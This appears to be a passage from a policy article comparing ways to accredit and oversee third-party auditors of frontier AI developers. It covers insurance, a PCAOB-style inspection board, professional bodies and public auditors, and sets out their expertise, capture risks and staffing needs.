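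LawAI would replace the verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's risk has to pay claims out of its own capital, so it has a reason to investigate properly and charge careless developers more. For ordinary losses, this deals with Scholl's point about incentives. But if a policy covers $1 billion and a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. It would also have to price an event that has never happened, and Freedman and Hadfield say insurers can't do this yet because they have no trusted outside assessment of the risk. Insurers may therefore need auditors before they can use premiums to make developers more careful.

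### A board that inspects the auditors

American accountants largely policed themselves until Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The big accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and about a month after the bankruptcy Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review.

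Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be accountants. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms it inspects or on a yearly vote in Congress.

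The board does all five of an accreditor's jobs. A firm must register before it can audit a company listed in the United States, and it must follow the board's standards. Inspectors visit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. They choose some audits at random and others because they look risky, then read the working papers and question the audit team. The board can fine a firm, bar individuals from the profession or cancel a registration. Auditors are still under pressure to please the companies that choose and pay them, but they now also have to consider how an inspector would judge their work.

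In 2024, inspectors still found that 39% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the firm's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% to 20%.

An audit firm can reach a correct conclusion without enough evidence, like the auditor who trusted the company's list of permissions, so these numbers don't mean that 39% of companies published false accounts. Inspectors also look for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But a large share of the inspected audits still fell short more than 20 years after Enron, in a field with mature standards and tens of thousands of trained people. The first audits of frontier AI developers will probably be worse, and nobody would know how much worse without inspections.

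Inspection seems to improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors worked in countries that refused to admit the board's inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and warned that a client might fail. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Gujarat's randomized trial, but the two results are consistent.

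The accounting board can examine only a small fraction of all audits, but an AI board could begin with few enough to examine every one, for example six a year if six developers were each audited annually.

The main objection is that accountants had detailed rules long before they had the board. Its inspectors can check an audit against those rules, but AI evaluators often invent the criteria for each job. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps her client define a good result "a hundred percent of the time." Financial audits also cover a fixed period, while an AI developer may change its model the week after the audit.

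The board's history shows that both industry and politicians can undermine an accreditor. KPMG hired former employees of the board, and KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for changing past audit work after obtaining those lists. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. An AI board would have even fewer experts to recruit from, so many of its inspectors would come from the auditors or developers and might hope to return.

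### Professional and industry bodies

Britain has chosen to build a profession before it builds a system of accreditation. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance:

- register or certify individual professionals;
- certify particular procedures, such as a test for bias;
- accredit whole firms.

The government chose to start with individuals, though it thought an official professional register would be premature. A consortium of professional and standards bodies would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills that assurance work requires, and a map of the information assessors need. Certification would come later, possibly beginning with auditors, whose work the government considers relatively mature.

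Its reasons for delay are mostly about standards. The technical standards for AI assurance are few and new, so certifying a procedure now could give the false impression that experts agree on it. Certification also tends to lock in methods that should keep changing, and it can be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, approval under a scheme called the Common Criteria takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has kept many firms out. Assurance firms also offer such different services that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all.

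Those are good reasons not to issue certificates hastily, but the lack of accreditation also causes problems. The UK government estimates that Britain's AI assurance market includes more than 524 companies, but says the quality of their services is unclear. UKAS, the national accreditation service, has not accredited any of the bodies that issue certificates in AI assurance, so companies buying assurance have little help in choosing a seller. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

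Accreditation based on ISO standards already exists for a narrower purpose. UKAS has been piloting it for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI. UKAS checks the certifying firm, and the certifying firm checks the company. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, told Fathom that accreditors are there to make sure "everyone is playing the game by the right rules." But because this standard concerns management, a certifier could be very good at checking whether a company has assigned responsibility for risks and still not know how to test whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons.

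Evaluators who test frontier models have also written their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, and it fits their work better than a general management standard does. But it can't make a developer agree, as SecureBio's four days with Astra showed. An evaluator that refused terms like SecureBio's might lose the work to one that accepted them.

A binding standard would help with that. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, argues in its headline that the White House accord "needs rules for people like me," and in its summary that such rules protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This is Scholl's race to the bottom from an auditor's perspective. An established firm that wanted to keep out cheaper competitors would make the same argument.

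Many of the people who comment on accreditation have interests of this kind. Schellman, A-LIGN, BABL AI and Humane Intelligence all sell assessments or related services. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has begun to offer a combined product with the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with certification and quarterly retesting of its AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that AIUC and Fathom are among the funders of the institute that Miles Brundage founded. Fathom doesn't sell audits. Firms that already do could write admission rules that suit themselves, though none of these interests makes the commenters' arguments wrong.

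Accreditation rules matter because, as Desai and Fathom both observe, the necessary skills are split between two groups. Assurance professionals know how to handle evidence and conflicts of interest, while technical evaluators know how AI systems fail. If an accreditor required ten years of experience in formal auditing, the large accounting firms would pass and METR probably would not. If it required published research on dangerous capabilities, the reverse would happen. Accrediting teams that combine the two sets of skills would be better than requiring every applicant to have both.

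Hadfield and Clark are skeptical of industry bodies for another reason: large companies can afford to send experts to every meeting. Hadfield and Clark cite research on American accounting that found industry groups supplied 60% to 65% of the comments on the standard setter's proposals. In frontier AI, a few developers employ most of the experts, so their share of comments could be even higher.

### Public bodies that do the critical audits

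A government could also do the most sensitive work itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, medical devices, nuclear power, telecommunications and accounting, mostly in the United States. For each system, they looked at who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

Public bodies tended to do more in industries that Stein and colleagues call "critical", where an accident could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking compliance is expensive and the auditor sees sensitive information. In aviation, government staff take part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government mainly checks the auditors. Industry concentration also matters, because an agency can audit a few large companies more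 easily than thousands of small ones.

Stein and colleagues recommend splitting the work on frontier AI along the same lines. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight would examine governance and security and run standard black-box tests. For example, a government team with security clearances would run a biological weapons test on the model without its safeguards, while a private firm could check whether the developer's safety committee had met on schedule.

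This division has strong advantages. The government team isn't seeking repeat business, and as few outsiders as possible handle the most dangerous version of the model. However, the study can't show that such arrangements work best, because it describes who audits in each industry and, as it acknowledges, did not measure how effective the audits were. Public control can also fail, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

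The obvious objection is staffing. Stein and colleagues counted about 1,800 people doing the relevant public work on aircraft and 1,200 on medical devices. Scaled to the US AI industry, worth $25 billion in 2024, these figures give 600 to 900 people based on aviation and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. They call the estimates rough, but conclude that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of auditing staff.

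If gathering evidence on a single threat takes up to a dozen auditors, a law covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would require up to 216 people to audit six developers at the same time (12 × 3 × 6). It would require up to 72 if each team could audit three developers a year. Neither figure includes the people who examine governance and security, or the accreditor's own inspectors.

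By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart, CAISI, had fewer. The British institute could probably supply several audit teams, but it also does research, and neither body can enter a company without the company's agreement. Turning them into statutory auditors would require new legal powers and new staff. It might also strain their relationships with developers that share information voluntarily.

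Governments would have to compete for experts with AI companies that pay far more. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms that an agency could call on when several developers release models at once. That would help, but the experts would bring their own ties to the industry.

Governments can write detailed standards. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. An auditor could apply it immediately. They add that nobody knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of AI systems, and a 95% refusal rate would be far too low for questions about making a virus.

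A public body's mandate can also change with the government. An executive order of October 2023 required the US standards institute, NIST, to develop guidance on auditing dangerous AI capabilities. Donald Trump's administration rescinded the order in January 2025 and later that year asked NIST to support a wider "ecosystem" of AI evaluations. An auditor that began a three-year program in 2024 could have lost its mandate and gained a different one before finishing it.

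### How the designs compare

| Design | Expertise | Capture by industry | Political interference | Number of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed competing verifiers | Could draw in specialists and money for new methods | High if developers choose the verifier; lower with neutral assignment | Officials can grant or refuse licenses for political reasons | Needs several firms, or neither competition nor removal is credible |
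| Oversight board | Needs few people, but they must be able to judge auditors' work | Moderate; staff move between the board and the firms | Depends on how its members are appointed and funded | Can work with few auditors; adds none itself |
| Professional or industry body | Close to current practice | High if large firms write the rules | Low | Could train many people, slowly |
| Public auditor | Strong on classified threats; struggles to match industry pay | Low for fees; officials may still rely on developers for information | High | Must hire its own staff, perhaps hundreds |

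Political interference is a current concern in the United States. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had been suspicious of the groups best suited to reviewing frontier models because of their supposed ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. The September accord softened the administration's position on outside auditors. But a licensing official who shared the earlier suspicion could turn away some of the most capable evaluators, and an official with the opposite views could favor them too readily.

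Written criteria, published reasons for every refusal, and a right to appeal to a court would limit this. Fixed, staggered terms for board members would help too, since one president could not replace them all at once. But these protections would also slow the removal of a bad auditor.

The four designs can work together, and the shortage of auditors is a good reason to combine them. A public body could run the few tests that require a model without safeguards. Private auditors could do the larger job of checking whether a company kept its promises. A small board could inspect their work, and professional bodies could train new auditors. This would use government specialists only where they are hardest to replace. It would also leave the developer less control than Illinois does, particularly if the board assigned the auditors.

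The British roadmap's reasons for waiting apply more to certifying methods than to inspecting audits. When the accounting oversight board began work, it adopted the profession's existing standards on an interim basis and replaced them over time. AI auditing has far fewer existing standards to adopt, but a state could still register every auditor provisionally, require each to publish its methods and conflicts of interest, and have inspectors read every audit in the first two years. The inspectors would learn which methods are reliable, and the state could then set stricter conditions for admission. To do this for its first audits, Illinois would need to find inspectors before 2028 from the same small group of people qualified to do the audits.
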